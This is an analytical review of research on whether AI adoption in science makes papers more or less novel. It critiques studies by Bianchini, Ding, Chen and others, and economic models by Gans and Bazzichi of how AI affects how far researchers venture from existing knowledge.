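Bianchini and colleagues conclude that researchers use neural networks mainly to cope with growing knowledge "within domains rather than across domains". In their summary, they state without qualification that adoption goes with lower recombinatorial novelty, but their tables support a narrower claim. Neural-network papers fall significantly short only in new pairs of health journals, which represent links between medical specialties. They show no significant shortfall when links between medicine and other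 sciences are also counted.

Neural-network papers seem to make more links that reach outside health journals than other papers do. Every new pair in the health-only set also belongs to the set without computer science, so the rise in the coefficient from −0.186 in the first set to −0.031 in the second has to come from pairs that include at least one journal from outside the health-only group. Among neural-network papers, 11.4% had a new pair in the set without computer science but none in the health-only set (32.4% minus 21.0%), compared with 6.0% of other papers. The study does find less joining of domains if a "domain" means a specialty such as psychiatry, but it gives no good reason to think that AI users kept within a whole science such as medicine or engineering.

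Even the shortfall within medicine may partly result from how the regression controls for references. As described, it controls for the total number, while the health-only indicator uses only references to health journals. Suppose two papers each cite 40 different journals. One cites only health journals, which make 780 pairs. The other cites eight computer science and engineering journals and 32 health journals, which leaves 496 health pairs. The second paper has 36% fewer chances of a new health pair even if its authors are just as adventurous within medicine, and controlling for total references does not correct this.

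This would also explain why the health-only effect is close to zero (−0.005) when papers are matched only on journal, field and year. That comparison ignores the length of the reference list, and neural-network papers have longer lists, which apparently make up for their references to work outside health. The estimate becomes −0.025 when the match also accounts for references and authors, and −0.033 with all the controls. Neural-network papers thus made about as many new combinations of health knowledge as comparable papers in the same journal and year, but fewer than papers with equally long reference lists.

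Bianchini and colleagues also used the indicator of Uzzi et al., which measures how unusual a paper's pairs of cited journals are. They sorted papers into four groups by whether the bulk of the references was conventional and whether the paper had some unusual pairs. In the health-only set, neural-network papers had about 36% higher odds than other papers (coefficient 0.308) of combining unusual pairs with mostly conventional references rather than mostly unconventional ones. None of the other eight coefficients, across the three reference sets, was significant.

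They take this as further evidence that AI users work in conventional territory. It is good evidence that these papers have a conventional core, but it does not show that they had fewer unusual pairs, since both groups in the comparison have them. If neural networks discouraged unusual combinations, their users should have appeared more often in the two groups without unusual pairs, and they didn't. Uzzi et al. also found that papers with a conventional core and a few unusual pairs produced the most hits.

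A much larger study, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), gives the deepening view some support beyond medicine. It covers more than 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. A language model separated papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it by extracting the sentences about methods from each abstract and classifying those methods. Three people independently checked 911 abstracts. Work that uses AI cites computer science more than other work does, but it does not cite other outside fields more. It also relies more on conventional statistical frameworks, such as logistic regression, and is concentrated in fewer topics.

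These results suggest that AI links each field to computer science but doesn't link the fields to one another. However, the study counts citations to each field, so it can't show whether a particular combination is new. If a biologist replaces ten citations to familiar chemistry journals with ten to chemistry journals that no biologist has cited before, the paper contains several new combinations, but the number of citations to chemistry stays the same.

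### Why users of a new method might avoid new combinations

Bianchini and colleagues suggest that researchers follow a "balancing strategy". A neural network is risky for a medical researcher because it may not work on the data, and colleagues or reviewers may distrust it. Researchers can offset this risk by applying the method to a question and literature they already know. A team that wants to try one might begin with a well-studied task such as finding tumours in scans, where it can compare the result with established methods.

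Their alternative explanation is that neural networks are better suited to well-defined problems, which established lines of research supply. If people avoid new combinations because the method is risky, the shortfall should fade as neural networks become routine. If the method itself favours well-defined problems, the shortfall should last until the technology changes. The published estimates pool 2001 to 2015, so they don't show which explanation is right.

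Researchers who were already cautious, or who worked in specialties with large standard data sets, may also have been more likely to adopt neural networks. The controls for field and journal reduce this problem but can't remove it.

Bianchini and colleagues don't regard the pattern as permanent. They qualify their description of AI with "at least as it is used today" and recommend measures to bring fields together, including shared workspaces and funding research by problem, such as a disease, instead of by discipline.

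### More citations, unevenly spread

Work that deepens a familiar field can still be influential. Bianchini and colleagues found that neural-network papers had received 10.32% more citations by 2019 than comparable papers. For a typical paper, using neural networks raised the probability of being among the 10% most cited in its field and year by 1.9 percentage points, and of being in the top 5% by 0.9 points.

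Citations to neural-network papers were also more widely dispersed. Bianchini and colleagues report a difference of 19.57%, although their printed coefficient, 0.136, implies about 14.6%. In the raw data, the median neural-network paper had 17 citations and the median of the other papers was 18, but the means were 38.3 and 35.5. A minority of highly cited papers accounts for the higher mean, so adopting neural networks did not bring the typical paper more citations.

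Matching on journal, field and year gives an estimated citation advantage of 0.192, or about 21% more citations if, as seems likely, the scale is logarithmic. Matching on all control variables reduces it to 0.063, or about 6.5%. Much of the apparent advantage therefore reflects other features of the papers, such as their longer reference lists.

The higher average fits the deepening view fairly well. Highly novel papers tend to win recognition late, whereas a paper that improves on a familiar task already has an audience. But fashion could produce the same result. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may adopt neural networks because everybody else does. They list this among the reasons for the wide dispersion, along with the difficulty of fitting a new instrument into existing practice and resistance to AI in sensitive areas of medicine. Castro-Torres and colleagues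 also find that work using AI receives more citations, but they call this advantage "unwarranted", partly because such work is also more likely to be retracted, except in some fields of physical science and engineering. They count citations over three years, and highly novel work tends to do badly in that period.

### The streetlight effect

Apart from attitudes to risk, the availability of data may explain why AI deepens existing fields. Economists call the tendency to research topics that already have data the "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes this concern about AI, which it credits to Tranchero and co-authors. AI works best in well-explored areas with plenty of data, so scientists who rely on it may concentrate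 on a limited set of topics. If they also use similar tools, they may converge on the same ideas and duplicate one another's work.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which accurate data can make a search worse, even though everyone acts rationally. Suppose five researchers each choose one of five projects in each of two periods. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. At the end of the first period, everyone learns what the chosen projects are worth. Researchers who choose the same project each receive its full value.

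If nobody knows anything in advance, the five researchers spread out and try all five projects. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first period. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In the second period everyone moves to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, so each researcher expects a total of about 14.6.

If everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6, a researcher who chooses it twice earns 12. A researcher who starts with an unknown project earns an average of 3.6 in the first period. In the second, that researcher has a 20% chance of moving to a project worth 15 and otherwise chooses the known one, for an average of 7.8. The total is 11.4, which is less than 12, so all five choose the known project, nobody finds one worth 15, and each earns 12 instead of 14.6. A lone explorer would lose only 0.6 on average and would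 raise the expected earnings of each of the other four by 1.8, but has no reason to take their gain into account.

The harm arises only if the known project is moderately good. If it is worth 15, everyone takes it and does as well as possible. If it is worth nothing, researchers avoid it and explore the rest.

### The experiment with gems

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students, recruited through the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics. Participants played in groups of five, and each group faced five mountains. Each mountain hid a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11. The players chose mountains one after another, saw which gems they had found, and then chose again. Each group played 20 rounds, for a total of 720, and each participant received the earnings from one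 round picked at random. The players started some rounds with no information and others knowing which gem one of the mountains hid.

In the 480 rounds in which everyone who chose a mountain received its full value, showing the players a ruby reduced the share of hidden mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, it reduced the group's chance of finding one by 56 percentage points. Group earnings fell by only about 5%, since a ruby is a decent prize. Showing a topaz had no significant effect, and showing a diamond raised earnings sharply.

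Competition weakened the effect. In rounds where only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, showing a ruby reduced exploration by about 20 points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points. The second figure was weakly significant, and earnings did not fall significantly. The effect disappeared when only the first player to choose a mountain earned anything from it. Hoelzemann and colleagues argue that science is closer to the version with shared rewards, and cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

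### Early leads in genetics

Hoelzemann and colleagues also examined the search for disease genes to see whether scientists behave like the players. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and the gene APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and didn't find the true cause, a mutation in another gene, until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, were weak, and researchers kept looking until they found the responsible gene in 1991.

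Hoelzemann and colleagues compared 4,760 diseases, using a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. Diseases whose best lead before 2000 was a moderately promising gene were 11 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The paper's abstract and introduction give larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years, which don't match its main table.

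A disease with only moderately promising genes may simply have no better gene to find. To address this, the study uses the fact that researchers tend to study a human gene early if mice have it too, because experiments are then cheaper. Some diseases have more moderately promising genes of this kind, and the resulting delay should come from convenience rather than the nature of the disease. This method gives far larger effects, a 60-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 16 years. Effects this large are hard to attribute to distraction alone, and diseases with many moderately promising genes in this group may also have fewer excellent ones. A more reassuring check includes only diseases for which someone had found a strong gene by 2019. The delay persists in those diseases, although exploration drops only in the first years after the early lead.

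The experiment and the genetic data make the streetlight effect credible as a description of how people search, but neither involves AI. Hoelzemann and colleagues connect the effect to AI in their conclusion, noting that AI systems often learn from uneven historical data and can reproduce that unevenness in their predictions. The streetlight effect would explain fewer links between specialties, and so less recombinatorial novelty, only if neglected projects tend to be the ones that make those links. A researcher who moves from a popular gene to a neglected one explores more but may cite exactly the same journals.

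The model also implies that the outcome depends on how many projects the AI makes predictions about. A prediction about one moderately good project can stop a search, whereas predictions about every project would leave little unknown. Hoelzemann and colleagues give AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of broad coverage. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a finding by Hill and Stein that, after AlphaFold2's release, basic research grew more on proteins whose structures had been unknown than on those with known structures.

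## The case that AI widens the range of combinations

When AI predictions cover a whole field, as AlphaFold's do for proteins, no single area is so much easier to study that researchers crowd into it. Optimists expect this kind of breadth from AI in general. They argue that AI adds new combinations by finding patterns among more pieces of knowledge than a person can keep in mind and by giving distant fields a common set of methods.

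In *Artificial Intelligence in Science: Promises or Perils for Creativity?*, a 2025 working paper for the European Commission, Bianchini and colleagues argue that AI could help scientists combine knowledge from different fields. They compare it to a "computational microscope", a term from Krenn and co-authors, because it detects structure in data that people can't read unaided. Finding a drug target, for instance, draws on chemistry, genomics and pharmacological modelling, and a scientist trained in one of these may miss a pattern that runs through all three. AI may also act as a "source of inspiration" if it reads literature from many fields and points out links that nobody has explored.

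The second argument is that the same AI method can be used in different fields. Engineers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, both to lay out computer chips and to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) also draws on Ronald Burt's sociological theory of structural holes, which holds that people who connect otherwise separate groups get information that others lack. A biologist who cites work on AI is in that position. The paper also predicts that citations will rise more slowly as the share of AI references grows, because an article that relies too heavily on AI loses its grounding in its own field.

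Neither argument is conclusive. The chip designers and the fusion researchers both borrowed from AI research without needing to read each other's work. A shared method may therefore link each field only to computer science, as the results of Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest. An AI that learns from past research may also steer scientists back towards it. Bianchini and colleagues take this risk seriously, and cite Messeri and Crockett's warning that researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.

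### New words in 80 fields

Bianchini and colleagues took about 2.9 million papers from 2000 to 2022 from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications. OpenAlex labels each paper with concepts from a hierarchy of more than 65,000. The team classified a paper as AI if its labels included artificial intelligence, machine learning or any of the 400 or more concepts beneath them. About 37% of the papers qualified.

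The sample does not represent science as a whole, because Bianchini and colleagues chose 80 fields that either used a lot of AI or published a lot of papers. Three of those fields (task assignment, grids and CMOS computer chips) supply 38% of the total. The AI label is also loose. In ten fields, including "body shape" and "chunking" (how people group information to remember it), every paper counts as AI, presumably because of where the database files these topics. Those ten can't affect the main estimates, which compare papers within the same field, but similar mislabelling elsewhere could. The team also tried counting only papers whose AI label had a confidence score above 0.5, but did not publish the results.

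They measured novelty from titles and abstracts, using data from Arts and colleagues, because they consider citation patterns a poor guide to new ideas. Four of their five measures are yes-or-no questions. Does the paper introduce a word that nobody had used before? Does it introduce a new noun phrase, a new pair of words or a new pair of phrases? In each case a later paper has to reuse the novelty for it to count. The fifth measure is semantic distance, which compares paper i with every paper j from the previous five years:

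$$\text{Semantic distance}_i = 1 - \max_{j}\,\cos(i,j)$$

A paper scores close to 0 if its text closely resembles at least one recent paper.

The two measures that use pairs come closest to recombinatorial novelty. However, they don't account for recombinant distance, so a new pair of words from the same specialty counts as much as one that joins two sciences. They are also easy to satisfy, since about 70% of papers contain a new pair of words and about 70% contain a new pair of phrases, while only 10% introduce a new word.

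AI papers did slightly better on all five measures after controls for the numbers of authors and references, international collaboration, literature reviews, field and year. A paper with a 70% chance of a new pair of words without AI would have about a 72% chance with it, and for a new pair of phrases the chance would rise to about 74%. The chance of a new word would go from 10% to just under 11%. Semantic distance, which reaches 0.5 in these data, was 0.005 higher.

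Part of the gain may come from how AI researchers name things. Among the new terms that caught on, Bianchini and colleagues found DeepDTA, which predicts how strongly drugs bind to their targets, and ClassyFire, which classifies chemical compounds. Machine-learning researchers usually name their models, and a name that later papers repeat counts as a new word. It can also form a new pair with any other word in the abstract, so one name may raise several measures at once. Other new phrases, such as "protein concavity", look more like new subjects of research. The team presents these as examples and did not count how many new terms were names.

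AI papers also received about 3% more citations than other papers. Their odds of being among the 10% most cited papers in their field and year were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the top 1% were 40% higher.

### Rough and smooth knowledge spaces

Bianchini and colleagues expected AI to help some fields more than others, depending on how the ideas in each field are linked. In what they call a smooth knowledge space, well-used links connect most ideas, so a scientist who knows one idea can easily reach the rest. In a rough one, ideas lie in clusters with few links between them, so a scientist may never come across a relevant idea in another cluster.

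They measured roughness with Lee and colleagues' indicator, which is high when a paper's more unusual pairs of references are rarer than chance would predict. A paper scores 0 if its 10th-percentile pair occurs as often as expected, and 1 if that pair occurs about 37% as often. They scored every paper and averaged the scores within each field.

Bianchini and colleagues expected the larger gains in rough fields, where people struggle most and AI has more room to help. But they also had doubts, because AI learns from regularities in its training data and rough fields may have few of them. Smooth fields have plenty of well-organised data.

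In the data, the gains were larger in rough fields. The table shows the difference in odds between AI papers and other papers, calculated from the published coefficients. The last two columns split fields at each year's median roughness.

| New element in title or abstract | All fields | Smooth fields | Rough fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | +8% | +4% | +10% |
| Phrase | +12% | +4% | +15% |
| Pair of words | +12% | +2% | +15% |
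| Pair of phrases | +22% | +9% | +26% |

Bianchini and colleagues say that AI has little to no effect on novelty in smooth fields. That is fair for new pairs of words but less so for new pairs of phrases, where the odds are still 9% higher with AI.

A second analysis pooled all the fields and let the effect of AI vary with roughness. For new pairs of phrases, the estimated coefficient for AI is 0.166 plus 0.093 times the field's roughness. AI papers therefore have about 8% higher odds of a new pair in a field with a roughness of −1 and about 30% higher odds in a field with a roughness of 1.

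Semantic distance showed the opposite pattern. AI papers were further from earlier work than other papers across fields, but the gap was smaller in rough fields. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that authors with an unfamiliar idea use familiar language so that their peers can follow them. The result is equally consistent with AI users in rough fields making many small additions to existing lines of research, each with its own new term.

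The roughness measure is an average of novelty scores, so it can't distinguish a field with fragmented knowledge from one whose researchers are unusually adventurous. The average also includes the AI papers. If medical researchers who use AI cite computer science journals, their papers may make medicine look rougher, and part of the link between roughness and AI's effect could then come from AI adoption.

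Even so, a new and much larger version of the study again found larger novelty gains from AI in rough fields. Bianchini and the same co-authors published it in *Research Policy* in 2026 as *AI in science: When and where it makes a difference*, and it covers more than 80 million papers in over 170 fields from 2005 to 2023. The link between roughness and citations is less clear. In the working paper, one analysis found a larger citation advantage in rough fields and another found none, and the team drew no conclusion.

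### Which fields and regions gain

AI papers did best on both novelty and citations in fields including cancer imaging, blood cancer, drug targets and rare diseases. In protein families and human genetics, they were cited more than other papers but were hardly more novel. In project estimation (forecasting a project's time and cost) and research on production rates, they did no better than other papers or did worse.

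Bianchini and colleagues use roughness to explain the first group. Cancer imaging, for example, combines medical imaging, molecular biology and data analysis. By contrast, research on workflow management advances in small steps within clear boundaries, and AI may make it more efficient without changing how its ideas fit together. They acknowledge that fields also differ in culture, data and computing power, which they could not measure.

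These field comparisons are less reliable than the pooled results because they are raw averages without controls, and several of the fields with large gains contain few AI papers. Based on the published counts, there are about 120 AI papers on blood cancer, 135 on rare diseases and 280 on cancer imaging. Project estimation has about 70,000, so the evidence of weak results there is much firmer than the evidence of strong results in blood cancer.

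AI papers had the largest advantage in novelty and citations in China, and smaller, similar advantages in the European Union and the United States. China's output of AI papers grew rapidly after 2016 and soon overtook that of the other two. From 2020, China also had the most AI papers among the 1% most cited. Bianchini and colleagues link this to heavy government investment, but they did not test that explanation. They caution that the regional figures average over fields, and that more new words do not necessarily mean more breakthroughs.

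### Comparison with the 2022 health study

The 2022 study, which Bianchini also led, found that neural-network papers in health made fewer new links between medical specialties. The difference in fields is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because some of the largest gains in the later study were in medicine. The later study covers papers up to 2022 instead of 2015 and a much broader set of AI methods. Unlike the earlier study, it does not control for each journal's age and impact factor.

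The two studies differ most in what they count as novel. The health study counted new pairs of cited journals, while the Commission study looked for new words and phrases. A team that trains a neural network to find tumours might coin several terms while citing the usual cancer journals. Its work would score well in the Commission study and poorly in the health study, so both results could be correct.

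Bianchini and colleagues could have checked this, because they had already calculated a reference-based novelty score for every paper to measure roughness. But they published only the field averages and did not compare the scores of AI papers with those of other papers.

### Using, adapting and building AI

Ding and colleagues made that comparison in June 2026, using the same indicator from Lee and colleagues. They compared 697,551 papers from 2004 to 2024 that use AI with 430,165 papers that don't. The second group comes from a random 2% sample of other OpenAlex publications, drawn to preserve each field's share. They excluded preprints because the databases often lack preprints' references.

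They also separated AI papers by the role that AI plays in them. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2025), in *Tracking AI's Scientific Anatomy*, had trained a classifier to do this with the help of two language models, GPT-4 and SciBERT. In tool papers, researchers apply an existing model to a problem in their field. In adaptation papers, they modify a model to suit the problem, and in foundational papers they develop new AI methods. Half of the AI papers in the 2026 study are tool papers, about 41% are adaptation papers and 9% are foundational.

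A paper counts as highly novel if its score is in the top 10% of its broad field. Among papers without AI, 9.6% reached this level, compared with 21.8% of AI papers. The gap widens to 16.1 percentage points after controlling for field, year, publication type and the numbers of references, authors, institutions and countries. The table gives the adjusted gap, in percentage points, between each kind of AI paper and papers without AI.

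| | All AI papers | Tool | Adaptation | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for unusual journal pairs | 16.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New phrase that a later paper reuses | 5.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Top 10% by citations, three years | 8.9 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Top 10% by citations, ten years | 9.6 | 8.7 | 11.6 | 8.6 |

Tool papers score highest on unusual journal pairs but lowest on object novelty, where adaptation papers are well ahead. Ding and colleagues' explanation is that a researcher who applies a finished model can keep the field's existing vocabulary, while one who rebuilds a model around a biological problem has to describe things that neither biologists nor computer scientists had named.

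The object novelty result is the less secure of the two. In the raw data, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase (20.6% against 22.4%). The AI advantage appears only after adding controls, so it depends heavily on choosing the right ones. Limiting the sample to papers with abstracts of 50 to 300 words increases the advantage to 7.0 points, so very short or long abstracts do not seem to produce it.

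Ding and colleagues count citations over three and ten years, and read the slightly larger ten-year figure as a sign that the advantage grows with time. This evidence is weak because the ten-year sample includes papers published as late as 2024, which have had only a year or so to collect citations.

The early citations are more informative. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top cited in their first few years, but AI papers are well ahead in citations after three years. Either AI papers avoid the usual delay, perhaps because AI is fashionable, or many of their unusual journal pairs are not the kind of novelty that meets resistance.

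### Novelty and citations combined

Ding and colleagues define creativity as novelty that other scientists find useful. They rank every paper by novelty and by citations, average the two ranks, and call the top 10% highly creative. When they measured novelty by journal pairs, AI papers were 11.6 percentage points more likely to reach this group using three-year citations and 10.3 points more likely using ten-year citations. When they used object novelty instead, the gaps were 5.6 and 4.9 points. Because the score is an average, a heavily cited paper can qualify with only fairly high novelty.

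The gaps hardly change when the team uses a different statistical method to combine novelty and citations. They are also similar when the team excludes papers with an American or Chinese co-author, which suggests that the advantage does not depend on the two countries that dominate AI research.

Another check drops all papers in computer science, where it is hardest to tell which papers use AI. The creativity gap based on journal pairs then rises from 11.6 to 13.6 points over three years and from 10.3 to 12.1 over ten. Tool papers lose their lead, with a three-year gap of 13.6 points against 14.0 for adaptation papers, so their lead in the full sample depends partly on computer science. Ding and colleagues report this check only for creativity, so it doesn't show what happens to novelty alone.

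### How much of the novelty is automatic

Ding and colleagues warn that the high novelty of tool papers may be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical". A biologist who applies a computer-vision program to images of cells has to cite work on both computer vision and cells, and the resulting unusual journal pairs can make the paper count as novel whatever the biologist discovers.

A few such citations can be enough. A typical paper in their sample has about 25 references, which make 300 pairs. If two of the references are to computer science journals and the rest are to biology journals, 46 of the pairs, or about 15%, join the two fields. The novelty score depends on the 10th percentile, so those two references can determine it.

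The weak object novelty of tool papers fits this explanation. Excluding computer science papers does not rule it out, because the biologist's paper stays in the sample with both references. A proper test would remove the references to computer science and recalculate the scores.

This explanation applies less easily to new phrases, because citing a computer science journal does not put a new term in the abstract. Adaptation papers' 10.2-point lead in object novelty is therefore better evidence of new ideas than tool papers' 19.1-point lead in journal pairs. But it is weaker evidence of recombination, because a new phrase may not combine existing ideas.

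In *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, a 2024 working paper, Chen, Ho and colleagues divided 93 million papers from 2000 to 2021 into those that feature AI and those that don't. They compared the novelty of the two groups in 19 fields year by year, using Uzzi et al.'s measure. The median AI paper scored 0.69 standard deviations higher than the median paper without AI, and the gap at the 90th percentile of novelty was 0.76. The gap was largest in basic science and smallest, or even negative, in the humanities.

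AI papers cited 53% more work from other fields than papers without AI did, which supports the view that AI widens the range of combinations. But they also cited 102% more work from their own field. If a paper without AI had ten references of each kind, the corresponding AI paper would have about 15 from other fields and 20 from its own, so the share from other fields would fall from 50% to about 43%.

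The outside references were also concentrated in fewer fields, mainly computer science, engineering and psychology. When Chen and colleagues separated the effects, the additional outside references raised novelty, but the concentration and the heavier citing within the field lowered it by more. AI papers were more novel overall only because a positive direct effect outweighed this loss. They attribute the direct effect to better search, but it is the part of the difference that their citation measures do not explain, so it could include anything else that distinguishes AI papers from others. Chen and colleagues worry that the concentration on a few fields may hurt creativity in the long run.

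## The case that the effect depends on how capable and how widely used the AI is

Most studies of AI adoption sort papers into those that use AI and those that don't. If weak and strong tools push researchers in opposite directions, or if a laboratory that automates a tenth of its work behaves differently from one that automates nearly all of it, a single average hides these differences. Several economists have therefore modelled researchers' choice of how far from existing knowledge to work, which the production function of Agrawal and colleagues doesn't include. In the newer models, more AI can first move researchers closer to existing knowledge and then farther from it, or the reverse.

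### Knowledge as points on a line

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) builds on the model in *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021). In that model, questions lie along a line and each has one answer. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, but the answers drift at random along the line (Brownian motion). Once someone has answered a question, people can guess the answers to others nearby, and the guesses get worse with distance.

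Decision-makers such as doctors and engineers use these answers. In the simplest version, a perfect answer is worth 1, an uncertain one is worth 1 minus its variance, and nobody acts on an answer whose variance exceeds 1. Between two known points a distance d apart, the variance averages d/6. A discovery at distance d beyond the frontier therefore creates a stretch of length d on which the average answer is worth 1 − d/6, so the discovery is worth

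$$V(d) = d\left(1 - \frac{d}{6}\right)$$

This value is highest at a distance of 3, where it equals 1.5. Beyond that, the gap behind the new point is so wide that poor guesses outweigh the gain from the extra length. Scientists in the model earn rewards in proportion to this value, so they would choose a distance of 3 if research cost almost nothing. Otherwise they choose a distance between 2 and 3, because reaching further costs more for the same chance of success.

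Gans adds an AI that perfectly answers every question between two known points, provided the points are no further apart than the AI's range. It can't help with wider gaps or with questions beyond the frontier. His example is AlphaFold, which he describes as interpolating between known protein structures.

### Working to the AI

Within the AI's range, guesses no longer lose value with distance, so a discovery at distance d is worth the full d. The table shows what a scientist with negligible research costs would do.

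| Range of the AI | Value of a discovery at the edge of its range | Value of the best discovery without AI | Distance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

In Gans's model, an AI with a range of 1 changes nothing, because the scientist does better by ignoring it. Once the range passes 1.5, the scientist chooses a less novel result to keep it within the AI's range, which Gans calls "working to the AI". Novelty drops from 3 to 1.5 at that point and doesn't return to 3 until the AI's range also reaches 3. Beyond that range, scientists pursue more novel results than they would without the AI.

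Gans does not regard the dip as a loss. Scientists choose less distant questions because the answers are more useful, and they also invest more in making each project succeed. A novelty indicator would fall while the value of research rose.

Gans also argues that the dip disappears if research is expensive enough, but his equations seem to imply that it never does. If the AI's range equals the distance a scientist would have chosen without it, the AI adds value at no extra cost. The scientist would therefore accept a slightly shorter distance to keep using it, however expensive research is. When research is very expensive, the equations put the switching points at ranges of about 0.9 and 2 instead of 1.5 and 3. Gans expects an AI whose accuracy fades gradually with distance to produce the same pattern without the sudden jumps.

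AI can also lead scientists to fill gaps between known points before they move the frontier. Suppose two known points are 3.6 apart. The gap between them is worth 3.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.44. A discovery in the middle splits it into two gaps of 1.8 and raises the total value to 2.52, a gain of 1.08. Without AI, moving the frontier gains 1.5, so scientists do that first. With an AI whose range is 2, the same discovery lets the AI cover both halves, which raises the total value to 3.6. The gain is now 2.16, against 2 for moving the frontier, so scientists fill the gap first.

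From a single starting point, discoveries are evenly spaced, each exactly one AI range beyond the last. Without AI, scientists reach less far than would be best for society because they ignore how their results help later researchers. A moderately capable AI makes this worse for a while, since scientists shorten their reach before a far-sighted funder would want them to. If the AI's range is long enough, scientists and the funder choose the same distance, and Gans concludes that funders should then worry less about ambition and more about helping projects succeed.

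### Whose AI changes novelty

In these examples, the people who apply research use the AI, and scientists respond to it even if they never use AI themselves. A structural biologist who picks an unusual protein because drug companies can already predict the structures of ordinary ones is working to the AI in Gans's sense, but a search for "neural network" in the biologist's abstract would find nothing.

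AI that scientists use in their own research has a different effect. In another summary of the same paper, Gans reports that it lowers costs within established domains and so encourages scientists to consolidate what they know, possibly in separate pockets. Bianchini and colleagues found that neural-network papers made fewer new links between medical specialties, which fits this prediction. The model's predicted rise in novelty under strong AI should affect adopters and non-adopters in a field alike, so comparing AI papers with other papers can't confirm or refute it.

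Gans assumes that AI only fills gaps between existing results, which he describes as the prevailing view. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) instead models an AI that can make discoveries beyond the frontier, doing the work of a brilliant researcher at a cost that rises with the distance from known answers. In the short run, human geniuses in this model specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. The papers that people write would then become more novel on average, even if AI's output mostly stayed close to known answers.

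### Novelty and growth

If researchers place results further apart, knowledge becomes sparser, which may or may not help growth. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) puts the gap-filling AI into a model of the whole economy. The AI makes dense clusters of results more valuable, because it can fill the gaps within them, but it also makes wide gaps less of a drawback. As in the other model, an AI with a modest range favours incremental research and one with a long range favours exploration.

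In the NBER's abstract of Gans's working paper, modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, while far-reaching AI slows growth by making knowledge sparser. In the abstract of the same paper on the economics database IDEAS, Gans concludes that AI with broad coverage speeds up long-run growth and that limited coverage holds back new ideas. The two abstracts agree about novelty but disagree about growth, likely because the NBER abstract's conclusions apply when the productivity of research depends on how dense knowledge is. Long steps between results leave researchers with less support if they need closely spaced results to build on, but are otherwise simply progress.

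The NBER version also implies that a monopoly supplier of AI can benefit society by restricting its use, and that competition among suppliers can worsen the distortion of research. These are surprising conclusions to base on a result whose sign changed between abstracts, and policymakers would need evidence on density before acting on them.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, also find that the effect changes direction, but for another reason. The AI they consider condenses knowledge for people to recombine, but sometimes filters out information that would have been valuable later. Faster progress in AI helps innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can slow innovation when the amount of knowledge is in between.

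### Firms that choose a distance

The scientists in Gans's model don't compete with one another. Competition is central to the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, in which firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. One of their examples of a distant combination comes from the Hubble Space Telescope. Scientists used algorithms to sharpen its first images, which a flaw in the main mirror had blurred, and the same algorithms later proved useful in medicine.

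In the model, distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge and earn more profit. AI performs a share α of research tasks and helps at every distance, but proportionally more at long ones. In the October 2026 version, the simulations use the following rate of success:

$$p(d) = p_0 \exp\left(\frac{-\beta d}{\lambda_0 + \lambda\alpha}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the rate for ideas that are right next to each other, β is the difficulty that distance adds, λ₀ is what people can bridge without AI, and λ is what AI adds. Setting β, λ₀ and λ to 1 gives these rates, as a share of p₀:

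| Distance | No AI | Half of tasks automated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.7 times |

Firms have to consider what happens after a success as well as how likely success is. If only the success rate mattered, they would respond to more AI by pursuing more novel projects.

### Why faster innovation can discourage bold projects

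Bazzichi and colleagues use an idea that economists call creative destruction. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation replaces its product, and then it earns nothing. If profit is 1 a year, the interest rate is r and rivals replace the firm at rate H, the monopoly is worth

$$\frac{1}{r+H}$$

AI raises H because it makes rivals more successful and lowers the cost of research, which draws in new firms. A higher H shortens every monopoly equally, so it doesn't favour modest projects by itself. In the model, however, a bold success also creates more opportunities for others, who then replace the pioneer sooner. Econophysics, which applies methods from physics to financial markets, is the paper's example of a distant combination that opened new directions for later researchers.

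Suppose a bold innovation attracts enough followers to be replaced 1.5 times as fast as a modest one, and the interest rate is 5%. If the modest innovation's monopoly faces replacement at 1% a year, the bold one faces 1.5%, so its monopoly is worth 1/0.065 instead of 1/0.06, a loss of about 8%. If AI has sped up innovation so that the rates are 10% and 15%, the loss is 25%. The loss is larger when innovation is faster, even though the bold innovation is still replaced 1.5 times as fast.

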